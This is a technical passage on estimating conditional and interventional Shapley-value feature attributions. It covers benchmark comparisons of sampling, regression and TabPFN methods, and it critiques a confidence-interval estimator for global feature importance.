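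A model with two yes-or-no features shows how a large inverted ratio can distort attributions. Suppose each feature is 1 for half of all applicants, and one applicant in a million has the combination (1, 0). The model outputs 1 for that combination and 0 otherwise, so on the data it is almost identical to a model that always outputs 0. But (1, 0) makes up a quarter of splices, which is 250,000 times its share of the data. An ordinary applicant with (1, 1) therefore gets interventional attributions of 0.25 and −0.25 for an output of 0. The two models differ only at (1, 0), which contributes almost nothing to their disagreement on real data but a lot to the interventional average.

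Any two correlated Gaussian features fall into the third case, even if the correlation is weak. When x₁ is extreme, values of x₂ near 0 become vanishingly rare in the data, but splicing still produces them. Exploiting this requires a nonlinear model, though. For a linear model of two standardised features with a positive correlation r, the combined size of the interventional attributions is at most 1/√(1 − r) times the standard deviation of the output, which is a factor of 10 at r = 0.99. Here 1 − r is the same small eigenvalue that made the conditional rule's matrix hard to invert. With near-duplicate features, the conditional rule therefore requires estimating an unstable inverse, while the interventional rule uses unstable coefficients from training.

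### A defect of the explanation, or a true report

Miroshnikov and colleagues regard the instability as a practical problem. Training gives a poor estimate of the difference between the coefficients of two near-duplicate features. In an ordinary regression, the variance of this estimate is proportional to 1/(1 − r), so at r = 0.99 it is a hundred times what it would be with uncorrelated features. When a bank retrains its model, the predictions may barely change while the main reason for a refusal switches from one feature to another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe such a case with income and debt-to-income ratio. They retrained models on 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them.

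The other reading is that the attributions correctly describe two different models. If the second income database stops updating, 2x₁ is unaffected and 2x₂ goes wrong. An engineer would want to know which model is running, and the conditional attributions would not help, because they are close to 1 and 1 for both models. Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP computes the right values for each model, and they blame the practice of explaining only one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same complaint about explanations in general, that even a perfectly faithful one describes an arbitrary member of a large set of equally good models.

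The second reading seems right about the computation, since the interventional values in these examples contain no error. The first reading is right about a common use of these values, because someone who takes 10 and −9 as facts about income, rather than about one set of coefficients, will be misled.

Switching to the conditional rule doesn't necessarily stabilise a ranking. Caraker and colleagues argue that if two correlated features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles, equally good models can still rank them in opposite orders. This is compatible with the continuity theorem, because attributions of 1.01 and 0.99 can swap order after a tiny change. Their experiments add little on this point. As they acknowledge, they tested the SHAP package's interventional mode, not the conditional rule. Their results for nearly equal effects also conflict. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same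 difference in effects, the order flips 48% of the time in one table and never in another.

Training can remove part of the instability. Chen, Covert and colleagues suggest ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients. The squares add up to 4 for 2x₁ and for 2x₂ but only 2 for x₁ + x₂, so the penalty favours the model that shares the weight. A lasso penalises absolute values, which add up to 2 for all three models, so it favours none of them. The ridge penalty's effect of sharing weight is also why the elastic net did so well on the leukaemia genes.

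Miroshnikov and colleagues instead cluster dependent features and treat each cluster as a single player. If the clusters are independent, their conditional and interventional values coincide, and the interventional values become as stable as the conditional ones. Clustering also reduces the number of coalitions to 2^m for m clusters. In the income example, the pair gets 2 under all three models. For 10x₁ − 10x₂ at (1, 0.9), the pair gets 1, instead of x₁ getting 10 and x₂ getting −9. However, the engineer can no longer see which database the model relies on.

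## Learning the conditional expectations: an eight-feature benchmark

For a linear model with Gaussian features, the conditional values can be computed from a formula. For most other models and data, analysts have to estimate the model's expected output for every coalition. They can do this without writing down p(x_S), either by sampling the unknown features from a fitted distribution or by regressing the model's output on the known features.

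### Sampling the unknown features

The simplest sampling method assumes that all features are jointly Gaussian and draws from the conditional Gaussian distribution given earlier. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that relaxes this assumption, the Gaussian copula. The copula method first replaces each value with the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, so the median becomes 0 and the 97.7th percentile becomes 2. It then draws the unknown features from a conditional Gaussian and converts the draws back to the original scales. The dependence between features is still Gaussian, so the method cannot represent extreme values that tend to occur together; vine copulas are more flexible.

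The *ctree* method in the comparison on the Pima records uses conditional inference trees, which assume no particular distribution. For each coalition, it grows a tree that splits the training rows on the known features. The explicand falls into one leaf, and the method takes values for the unknown features from the training rows in that leaf.

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a row into a short random code and reconstructs the row from it. One version, VAEAC, trains on rows with some features hidden and learns to fill them in. A single network therefore serves every coalition, while *ctree* needs a new tree for each. Yeh and colleagues trained a related autoencoder on small colour photographs and found that its samples disagreed even with the known pixels, for example by changing the colour of a truck. An analyst can paste the known pixels back in, but the filled-in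 pixels may then not match them.

The energy-based model of Lu and colleagues, the pair of networks that estimates normalising constants, also covers all coalitions at once. They train it by hiding a growing share of the features. They argue that autoencoders introduce an extra error because one network has to approximate the codes for every row.

The difficulty of dividing by p(x_S) remains even though none of these methods evaluates it directly. The Gaussian method requires a matrix inverse, and the energy-based model requires a normalising constant for each coalition. With *ctree*, the average divides by the number of draws from a leaf, and a leaf for unusual values must either hold few rows or include dissimilar ones. An autoencoder has no explicit denominator, but few of its training rows resemble a rare x_S, so its samples there are largely extrapolation.

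### Why squared-error regression gives the conditional expectation

Suppose an analyst knows only x_S and has to predict the model's output with a single number c. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S=x_S\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr) + \bigl(v_{\text{cond}}(S)-c\bigr)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on c, so the best prediction is the conditional value itself. In the four-cell table, 90% of applicants from the postcode have an output of 1 and the rest have 0. Predicting 0.9 for all of them gives an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for predicting 1 and 0.25 for predicting 0.5.

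A regression g has to make predictions for all values of x_S, not just the explicand's. Its expected error over the whole population is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\bigr] + \int p(x_S)\,\bigl(v_{\text{cond}}(S;x_S)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2\,dx_S.$$

The marginal density is now a weight instead of a denominator. If g is off by 0.1 for applicants from the postcode, the loss rises by 0.005 when half of all applicants live there, but by only 0.0002 when 2% do. Errors at rare values barely affect the fit, and few rows are available to correct them. The prediction for an unusual explicand therefore depends heavily on the shape chosen for the regression, such as a straight line or a set of steps.

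### One regression per coalition or one for all

An analyst can fit a separate regression for each coalition S, using only the columns in S. This takes 254 regressions for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen. A surrogate model instead covers every coalition with a single regression.

Most regressions need inputs of a fixed length, so Olsen and colleagues turn each training row into one row per coalition, with zeros for the unknown features and an indicator for each feature that is unknown. For the loan applicant with an income of $90,000, a debt of $5,000 and 12 years in the job, the six rows are:

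| Income ($1,000s) | Debt ($1,000s) | Job (years) | Income unknown | Debt unknown | Job unknown | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 90 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The indicators distinguish a debt of zero from an unknown debt. The target is always the model's score for the complete applicant. With 1,000 training rows, the expanded table has 254,000 rows for eight features and 65.5 million for sixteen. A neural network can be trained without storing this table by drawing a random coalition for each row during training.

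A sampling method runs the model on many completions for every coalition and explicand, while a regression method runs it once per training row. But the feature distribution fitted for sampling does not depend on the model, so an analyst can reuse it for any model of the same data, whereas a regression has to be refitted whenever the model changes.

### The *shapr* package

The *shapr* package offers both routes in R, and the wrapper *shaprpy* makes them available in Python. For the regression route, users can use any method from the R library *parsnip* or write their own. Jullum and colleagues mention only one other library that handles conditional values in general, *shapiq*, which has a simple tree-based regression.

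When there are too many coalitions, *shapr* samples them and pairs each with its complement. It also corrects a defect in KernelSHAP's counting of repeated draws, which can give two coalitions of the same size different weights by chance. If a coalition has probability p of being drawn and there are L draws, the package instead uses a weight proportional to

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^L},$$

where the denominator is the probability that the coalition appears at least once. Jullum and colleagues cite experiments in which pairing and reweighting matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions. The saving is especially useful with separate regressions, because each omitted coalition is a regression that nobody has to fit.

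### The 2023 comparison

Olsen and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data. They drew eight features from a Gaussian distribution in which features i and j have correlation ρ^|i−j|, with ρ equal to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, even the first and last features have a correlation of 0.48. They used 1,000 rows for training and explained 250 others. Since they knew the distribution, they could compute nearly exact Shapley values by drawing many completions from the true conditional distributions. They measured error as the average absolute difference between these values and the estimated ones over all features and explicands.

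The benchmark covered six classes of method: the interventional rule, which ignores the dependence between features; kernel weighting; parametric distributions such as the Gaussian; generative methods (*ctree* and VAEAC); separate regressions; and surrogates. The models explained ranged from a linear regression to curved functions with interactions.

Separate linear regressions were the most accurate for a linear model with dependent features, but they did poorly once the model included products of features. For the curved models, the parametric methods had the smallest errors whenever the features were dependent. Generative methods usually came next at low and moderate correlations. At ρ = 0.9, separate projection pursuit regressions, which add up smooth functions of weighted sums of features, beat the generative methods. Ignoring the dependence worked well at ρ = 0 but was often the worst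 choice at high correlations.

The amount of training data hardly changed this order, except that ignoring the dependence between features became relatively more accurate when there were only 100 training rows. With so little data, a biased method that needs no fitting can compete with a correct one that must be fitted.

The table shows the processor time on a laptop to explain 250 predictions of a curved model with two interactions, at ρ = 0.5.

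| Method | Fitting | Drawing completions | Running the model or regression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring dependence | 5 s | 20 s | 35 min 17 s | 35 min 41 s |
| Gaussian | under 0.1 s | 1 min 23 s | 35 min 36 s | 36 min 59 s |
| *ctree* | 3 s | 3 min 47 s | 10 min 31 s | 14 min 21 s |
| VAEAC | 56 s | 3 min 8 s | 34 min 41 s | 38 min 45 s |
| Separate linear regressions | 0.3 s | – | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
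| Separate projection pursuit | 1 min 39 s | – | 0.3 s | 1 min 40 s |
| Separate random forests | 58 min 46 s | – | 5 s | 58 min 51 s |
| Surrogate boosted trees | 39 s | – | 0.4 s | 39 s |
| Surrogate neural network | 7 h 31 min 44 s | – | 2 s | 7 h 31 min 46 s |

The Gaussian method took only about a minute longer than the method that ignores dependence between features. Both ran the model 15.9 million times, on 250 completions for each of 254 coalitions and 250 explicands, and those runs took up nearly all the time. (*ctree* needs fewer runs because it draws many duplicates and runs the model on each distinct row only once.) Conditioning on the known features therefore added little to the running time of a sampling method in this test. The Gaussian method does assume that the features are Gaussian, which was true here.

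The totals for sampling methods also depend on the model's speed. The same 15.9 million runs took about 3 seconds with a linear model. For regression methods, the time goes into fitting, which an analyst does once. After that, projection pursuit explained all 250 predictions in less than a second, while the Gaussian method took about 9 seconds per prediction.

### TabPFN: regression without retraining

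Separate regressions did well in that comparison, but fitting a strong model hundreds or thousands of times is slow. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, which Olsen and Christensen released in February 2026, avoids the repeated fitting by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. Given rows with known targets and new rows without them, TabPFN predicts the missing targets in a single pass without changing its weights. For a new coalition, the user only supplies different columns.

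Olsen and Christensen tried four ways of using it:

- **Separate.** TabPFN receives only the columns in S, once for each coalition.
- **Direct surrogate.** TabPFN receives the complete training table, and the explicand's unknown features are marked as missing.
- **Augmented surrogate.** The training table also contains missing values, with some rows for every coalition. Its total size is about 50,000 rows, the usual limit for version 2.5. That allows about 197 rows per coalition with eight features but only three with fourteen.
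- **Augmented surrogate by size.** Each coalition size gets its own table of up to 50,000 rows. With eight features, there are 70 coalitions of size four, so each gets about 714 rows.

They repeated the hardest simulation from the 2023 study, with the same eight features, correlations and numbers of rows. The underlying function was

$$1+\sum_{j=1}^{8}\beta_j\cos(x_j)+0.8\,g(x_1,x_2)-g(x_3,x_4), \qquad g(a,b)=ab+ab^2+a^2b,$$

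with coefficients β between −0.8 and 1. They added noise, fitted a smooth model that allowed for the two interactions, and explained that model's predictions.

The parametric methods were again the most accurate. TabPFN was the best of both the separate regressions and the surrogates. The generative methods were more accurate than TabPFN at ρ = 0 and slightly more accurate at ρ = 0.3, but less accurate at 0.5 and 0.9. Simpler separate regressions were less accurate because they could not capture the curved interactions.

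By default, TabPFN averages eight predictions from slightly altered inputs. Using a single prediction gave about the same errors and cut the total time for the separate approach from 210 to 64 seconds on a graphics processor. Version 2, the default version 2.5, and a variant of version 2.5 with additional training on real tables also differed little.

The direct surrogate did badly in every version. Olsen and Christensen suspect this is because an unknown feature is given to TabPFN as an entirely missing column, which rarely occurred in the synthetic training tables. Supplying examples with missing columns helped considerably, and the augmented surrogate by size performed best among the surrogates at every correlation.

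### When the assumed distribution is wrong

The parametric methods had an advantage in these simulations because the data were Gaussian. Both studies also used features from a Burr distribution, which is skewed and has heavier tails. In the 2026 study, the parametric methods were markedly less accurate on these features. In the 2023 study, a method that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, VAEAC was generally second, and the Gaussian method did worse than it had on Gaussian data.

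In a Gaussian distribution, known values shift the average of the unknown features but never change their spread, whereas in a Burr distribution, large known values also increase the spread. A Gaussian fitted to Burr data therefore gives the wrong spread, especially for explicands with extreme values. If the model is curved, this error changes its average output.

A conditional estimate with a badly chosen density can be further from the true conditional values than an interventional estimate is. On a dataset of red wines, for example, the Burr method had an error score of 0.202, compared with 0.145 for ignoring the dependence.

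### Five tests on real data

Both studies lacked true Shapley values to compare with, so they measured the squared difference between the model's complete prediction f(x) and the estimated v(S), averaged over test rows and all partial coalitions. By the regression identity, this average equals the squared error in v(S) plus a constant that is the same for every method. A lower score therefore means a better estimate, but even perfect estimates would not score zero.

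Errors in different coalitions can also cancel in the Shapley formula, so a better score does not guarantee better attributions, though ranking by score and ranking by attribution accuracy gave similar results in the simulations. The score also counts every coalition equally. With fourteen features, coalitions with one known feature make up less than 0.1% of the score, but marginal contributions starting from them get 7% of the weight in the Shapley formula.

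The five tests used four datasets, because the abalone data were used twice, once with the animals' sex and once without. The abalone models predict the shellfish's age from its measurements. The diabetes data are the 442 records that Sundararajan and Najmi used. The wine model predicts a quality score, and the Adult model uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes, 10 features | Wine, 11 features | Adult, 14 features |
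|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explained | projection pursuit | projection pursuit | linear | random forest | boosted trees |
| Ignoring dependence | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | – | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | – | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
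| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | **0.071** | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | **0.026** |
| Separate TabPFN, best version | **1.135** | **1.142** | **0.125** | 0.129 | 0.029 |

TabPFN had the best score in the first three tests. On the abalone data, it improved on the best earlier method by about 3%. With eight features, TabPFN took 4 minutes on a GPU, while VAEAC had taken nearly 12 hours on a CPU. The times are not directly comparable because the hardware differs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

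On the diabetes data, separate linear regressions scored almost the same as TabPFN (0.126 versus 0.125) and took about 2 seconds rather than 12 to 14 minutes. The model there is linear and most of the features look roughly Gaussian, so linear regressions fit the conditional expectations well.

Tree-based regressions did best in the last two tests, where the models were built from trees. The outputs of such models jump at thresholds, while TabPFN's predictions are smoother. Olsen and colleagues had already recommended choosing a regression of the same form as the model. TabPFN also did worse in the simulations when the model was a random forest.

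Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as only marginally worse where it loses. That is reasonable for the Adult data, where TabPFN achieved 80% of the best method's improvement over ignoring the dependence. On the wine data it achieved only 22%, and some versions scored no better than ignoring the dependence. TabPFN's score there was 0.129 and the best method's was 0.071, which implies that TabPFN's estimates of v(S) were typically off by at least 0.24 points of wine quality. TabPFN took less than half an hour on the wine data, compared with more than 9 hours for separate random forests, but boosted trees scored 0.082 in under two hours.

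The Adult data show how computing time grows with the number of coalitions. Explaining 162 predictions took 35 days of processor time with separate boosted trees and 98 days with random forests, including the time to tune them. VAEAC took five and a half days and scored nearly the same. TabPFN took about 11 hours with a single prediction per row and almost three days with eight, and scored 0.029 either way.

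The surrogate versions of TabPFN were generally less accurate than the separate one. The best of them beat every older method on the abalone data but took one to three hours. The direct surrogate could be less accurate than a method that ignores the dependence between features. On the diabetes data, the variant with additional training on real tables scored above 0.4 (lower is better), more than twice that method's score.

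### Can a surrogate be too flexible?

Yeh and colleagues' main objection to surrogates is the result mentioned earlier, that a perfectly flexible one gives the same answer as averaging over matching rows. Their proof starts from the training loss,

$$\sum_S k_S \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x^i)-g(x^i_S)\bigr)^2,$$

where k_S is the probability of choosing coalition S during training. All rows with the same values on S get the same prediction, because the surrogate receives the same input for each of them. If the surrogate is free to choose that prediction separately for every coalition and every set of values, the best choice is the average output of the rows in question. This is exactly the matching estimate, with the same equal attributions when every value is unique.

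The argument is correct, but its premise rarely holds in practice. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularisation, which penalises complicated fits, may prevent the collapse. A smooth regression also cannot make unrelated predictions for two applicants with almost the same income, so it has to average over neighbours. The theorem does not apply to TabPFN because TabPFN does not minimise a loss over the rows it receives.

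Testing on new rows can also show that a surrogate has memorised its training data. If the surrogate returns the output of the nearest training row, its error includes the natural spread of the outputs twice, once for the new row and once for the memorised one, so its score is about double the lowest possible value. In the 2023 comparison, a neural-network surrogate tied with separate projection pursuit for the best score on the seven-feature abalone data, at 1.169, so it had evidently not memorised the rows.

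Yeh and colleagues also object that a surrogate is fitted only to the model's outputs at the data rows, while the true conditional expectation depends on its outputs elsewhere. This loses useful information when data are scarce. But the rows are drawn from the distribution that defines the conditional value, so with enough of them a suitably regularised regression can approach the right answer. A sampling method runs the model on new inputs, but this helps only if those inputs are realistic.

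Their experiment shows how badly a surrogate can perform for an extreme explicand. It uses the earlier example, in which the model ignores the third feature and the explicand is (3, −3, 10). The surrogate was a nearest-neighbour regression with Gaussian weights. Even with 100,000 rows, it gave the third feature more importance than the other two received on average. Sampling from the estimated density had corrected this error with far fewer rows.

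A linear regression would avoid most of this error. At x₃ = 10, the correct prediction is 0, but the nearest-neighbour surrogate predicts close to 60. A straight line fitted to 1,000 other rows, predicting the output from x₃ alone, would have a typical error of about 4.5 there. The line works because the true relationship is flat, and it would fail if the relationship changed beyond the range of the data. Testing on held-out rows could not determine which shape is right near x₃ = 10, because almost no rows have values in that region.

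## Testing global importance without a density in the denominator

Errors for rare explicands matter less when the goal is to estimate a feature's average importance over the whole population, for example to decide which features are worth collecting. In September 2026, Gnasso published an estimator of this average under the conditional rule, with confidence intervals and a standard error that contains no inverse density.

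### Importance over the whole population

Gnasso scores a coalition by how well its features predict the model's output:

$$V(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v_{\text{cond}}(S;X))^2\bigr].$$

X is a random draw from the population, and v_cond(S; X) is the conditional value with X as the explicand. V is minus the variance of the model's output when no features are known, and 0 when all are known. The global importance Ψ_i is the Shapley value of feature i computed from V, so the importances add up to the variance of the output. None of them is negative, because extra information never makes the best prediction worse on average.

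In the four-cell tables, where the model outputs 1 for a high income and ignores the postcode, the variance is 0.25.

| | Common postcode | Rare postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared error knowing the postcode | 0.09 | 0.2467 |
| Importance of income | 0.17 | 0.2484 |
| Importance of postcode | 0.08 | 0.0016 |

A high earner in the rare postcode still gets an attribution of 0.2 for postcode, but the feature's global importance is close to zero because only 2% of applicants live there.

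### The copula ratio

Gnasso estimates the conditional values by sampling from a copula, which describes how features depend on one another after replacing each value with its percentile. If u_j is the percentile of x_j and p_j is the density of feature j alone, the joint density is

$$p(x) = c(u_1,\dots,u_d)\prod_{j=1}^{d} p_j(x_j).$$

The copula density c equals 1 everywhere if the features are independent. Dividing by the marginal density of x_S gives

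$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S) = \frac{c(u)}{c_S(u_S)}\prod_{k\notin S} p_k(x_k),$$

where c_S is the copula density of the known features. Their single-feature densities cancel, so it no longer matters whether a known value is rare by itself. With one known feature, c_S is 1. With two or more, it is small for unusual combinations. Suppose income and debt have a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.9. For somebody at the 84th percentile of both, c_S is about 3.7. For somebody at the 84th percentile of income and the 16th of debt, it is about 0.0003, although neither value is unusual.

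Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, use this ratio to weight data rows, then divide by the sum of the weights instead of c_S. A vine copula builds the dependence among all features from two-feature copulas, so eight features require 28 of them. Each of these copulas can have a different shape, so a vine can represent features that take extreme values together. To keep estimation manageable, analysts usually assume that a copula's shape does not depend on the values of the features it is conditioned on.

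Vines make only some conditional distributions easy to sample. If a vine of the type Aas and colleagues use links four features in the order 1-2-3-4, drawing features 3 and 4 given 1 and 2 is simple, but drawing 2 and 3 given 1 and 4 requires slow numerical integration. Aas and colleagues therefore fit several vines with different orders. Gnasso presents vines as the flexible option but uses a Gaussian copula in all the reported experiments.

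### Why averaging removes the inverse density

The width of a confidence interval depends on how much a single data row can change the estimate. When an analyst averages over rows that match one explicand on discrete features, a row changes the estimate of v(S) by about

$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{\mathbb{1}[X_S=x_S]}{p(x_S)}\,\bigl(f(X)-v(S)\bigr).$$

The inverse density appears because only the matching rows have any influence, and each has more when there are fewer of them. The variance is s²/(n p(x_S)), the square of the standard error given earlier for matching rows. With kernel weights of bandwidth h, the number of usable rows is roughly proportional to n h^|S| p(x_S), so at h = 0.1 each additional known feature reduces that number by about a factor of ten.

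Confidence intervals for one explicand are still possible. Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022) proved in *Shapley Curves* that smoothing-based estimates are approximately normal in large samples. However, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* notes that the errors of these estimates shrink more slowly than the usual 1/√n.

A population average weights each group by its probability, which cancels the inverse density in the variance. If a group has probability p and within-group variance s², the estimate of its mean from n total samples has variance s²/(np). Weighting that estimate by p multiplies its variance by p², so the group contributes p² × s²/(np) = p s²/n to the variance of the average, which is small for rare groups.

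Errors in the conditional values matter even less here because the loss is squared. For an estimate v̂ fitted on separate data,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat v-v)^2\bigr].$$

The cross term is zero because f − v averages to zero among inputs with the same x_S. In the rare-postcode table, overstating one cell by 0.002 cut a resident's attribution to the postcode by about 20%, but it changes the postcode's global importance by about 0.00007, or 4%.

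If the errors in v̂ shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their squares shrink faster than n^(−1/2) and become negligible next to sampling error. The standard error is then that of a simple mean. Gnasso's proof bounds the effect of these errors by their size instead of their square. That bound is too weak, but the identity above supplies the missing step for a fixed model.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude very small denominators, because they require a joint density that stays above some positive number on a closed, bounded region. If that region is a box, every marginal density p(x_S) has a positive minimum. Gnasso's own simulations use Gaussian densities, which fall towards zero in the tails, so the simulations do not strictly satisfy this condition. The theorem also requires sufficiently accurate estimates of the conditional distributions, and Gnasso assumes the necessary convergence rate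 for vines without proving it.

### The estimator

1. Split the rows into three groups. For each group, fit the copula on the other two, so that no row helps to fit the copula used to evaluate it. This is called cross-fitting.
2. Draw 30 random orders of the features. In each order, let S be the features that come before feature i.
3. For every row in the group, draw 20 completions given x_S and estimate the squared error of predicting f(x). Repeat with feature i known as well, and take the drop in squared error as the feature's contribution.
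4. Average the contributions over orders and rows. The standard error is the standard deviation of the row averages divided by √n, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

Estimating the conditional value by averaging B Monte Carlo draws biases the squared error upward by the conditional variance of the output divided by B. For a high earner in the postcode, the output is 1 and the conditional value is 0.9, so the true squared error is 0.01. The conditional variance is 0.09, so 20 draws give 0.0145 on average.

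Gnasso removes this bias by splitting the draws into two independent batches of ten, with averages a and b, and using (f − a)(f − b) instead of a square. The expected value of this product is exactly (f − v)². Without the correction, the sum of the importances would be 5% too high with 20 draws. The correction can produce slightly negative estimates for unimportant features.

### Simulations with independent features

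The main test uses five independent standard normal features and the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃, for which the importances are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. With 500 rows and 100 repetitions, the intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. With that many repetitions, coverage typically varies by about two percentage points by chance, so these figures are consistent with the intended 95%. Sampling from the exact distribution instead of the fitted copula gave similar coverage, 92% to 97%.

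A second simulation measured how often the method declares x₁ important. It did so in 5% of repetitions when the coefficient was 0, as intended, and in 99% when the coefficient was 0.25. The 5% result is reassuring because the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem requires a feature's contributions to vary, and a feature with zero importance contributes exactly zero for every row.

### Correlated features and the missing source of error

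The conditional rule is mainly of interest when features are dependent, and there the intervals do worse. Gnasso repeated the test with correlated x₁ and x₂:

| Correlation | Coverage for x₁ | Coverage for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

In a separate run with a correlation of 0.9, coverage for x₁ worsened with more data, falling from 0.76 with 500 rows to 0.46 with 2,000. Gnasso attributes this to near-singular conditional distributions, which slow the convergence of the copula estimate, and recommends grouping highly correlated features or using a bootstrap standard error.

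The 30 random orders are a more likely cause. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ reduces the squared error by 2.9² = 8.41 if it comes before x₂, but only by 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 if it comes after. The true importance is the average, 4.585. A random sample of orders rarely has x₁ first exactly half the time. If all rows in a group share the same 30 orders, the three groups use 90 orders in total, which adds an error of about 3.83/√90 = 0.40. The reported standard error omits this sampling error, and adding rows does not reduce it.

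| Rows | Reported standard error | Actual standard deviation | Prediction including random orders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The predictions match closely without any contribution from the copula. Independent features were unaffected because, in a linear model, each contributes the same amount in every order. Gnasso varied the number of orders and found little effect, but only with independent features, for which the number of orders could not matter.

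The program could easily avoid this error by evaluating all 16 coalitions of the five features that exclude x₁. With more features, it could pair each order with its reverse, which would put x₁ before x₂ exactly half the time. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, include a separate term for sampled coalitions in their standard error. Gnasso notes that the sampling error becomes negligible if there are at least as many orders as rows.

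### The effect of a wrong copula

Gnasso also bounds the error from choosing the wrong family of copulas. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true copula to the best one in the chosen family, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of their densities. If the model's output always lies between −M and M, then

$$\bigl|\Psi_i^{\text{true}}-\Psi_i^{\text{wrong}}\bigr| \le 4M(2M+L)\sqrt{2D},$$

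where L limits how much a conditional value can change when the conditional distribution changes.

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. A change in distribution alters the average of a bounded function by at most a multiple of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(D/2), so halving the bound requires cutting the divergence D to a quarter. For small differences, D grows with the square of the distance. Coins with a 50% and a 51% chance of heads, for example, have a distance of 0.01 and a divergence of about 0.0002, so the bound √(0.0002/2) is also about 0.01.

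The bound confirms that a small enough copula error is harmless, but it is too loose to check a real analysis. L = 2M works for any bounded model and gives a bound of 16M²√(2D). No importance can exceed M², so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.002. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of only 0.06 is that far from independence.

The divergence D includes the average divergence between the conditional distributions, weighted by the probability of x_S. For known values with probability p, the divergence between the conditional distributions could be as large as D/p, so the bound is much weaker for a single rare explicand than for the population average.

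To test the effect of fitting the wrong copula, Gnasso generated x₁ and x₂ from a Clayton copula, in which low values tend to occur together, and fitted a Gaussian one. Coverage was 0.80 for x₁ and 0.88 for x₂, and the average errors were −0.109 and 0.094. The dependence was about as strong as a Gaussian correlation of 0.87. Coverage was even lower with the correct copula at a correlation of 0.9, so the wrong copula may not be the main reason for the low coverage.

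### Concrete and house prices

Gnasso then explained boosted-tree models for two real datasets, each with eight features. For the strength of 800 concrete samples, the most important features were age (108 squared megapascals, with a standard error of 5.6), cement (65) and water (38). Ash was the least important, at 5.3. For house values in 2,000 Californian districts, median income was 2.9 times as important as the next most important feature, latitude.

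All 16 features were significant after a correction for multiple tests. This is a weak finding, since the conditional rule also assigns importance to features the model does not use. The standard errors may also be too small. The housing features include counts of rooms, bedrooms, people and households, which tend to rise and fall together, and Gnasso does not group them. Ash would no longer be significant if its true standard error were just over 1.5 times the reported one.

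### Other intervals for both rules

Gnasso knows of no earlier method with valid intervals for conditional importance, and classes Williamson and Feng's as closer to the interventional rule. But their method scores a coalition by how well the best possible prediction from x_S performs. If the score is R², the share of variance explained, that best prediction is the conditional expectation. Applied to the model's own output, their measure is Gnasso's importance divided by the output's variance. (*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*, also from 2020, gives intervals for Shapley shares of R² too.)

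Williamson and Feng fit a regression for each sampled coalition, so they need no density. In simulations with 200 features, including a pair with a correlation of 0.7, their confidence intervals' coverage rose to the intended 95% as the number of rows grew. On 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features, they needed regressions for only 119 different coalitions, which took two hours. They consider intervals for a single observation "difficult, if not impossible". Gnasso's approach needs only one copula per group of rows to handle all coalitions, but that copula must be correct.

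In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared interventional Shapley value. The absolute value is not differentiable at zero, so the standard theory does not apply to it. They replace it with a smooth function that approaches it as the sample size grows.

Gnasso describes a regression function as the only thing they have to estimate, but they also need densities. Whitehouse and colleagues explain the unknown average outcome for each input instead of a fixed model's output. Their regression is least accurate for rare combinations of features, which splicing produces more often than the data do. To correct for this, they use prediction errors on real rows, weighted by

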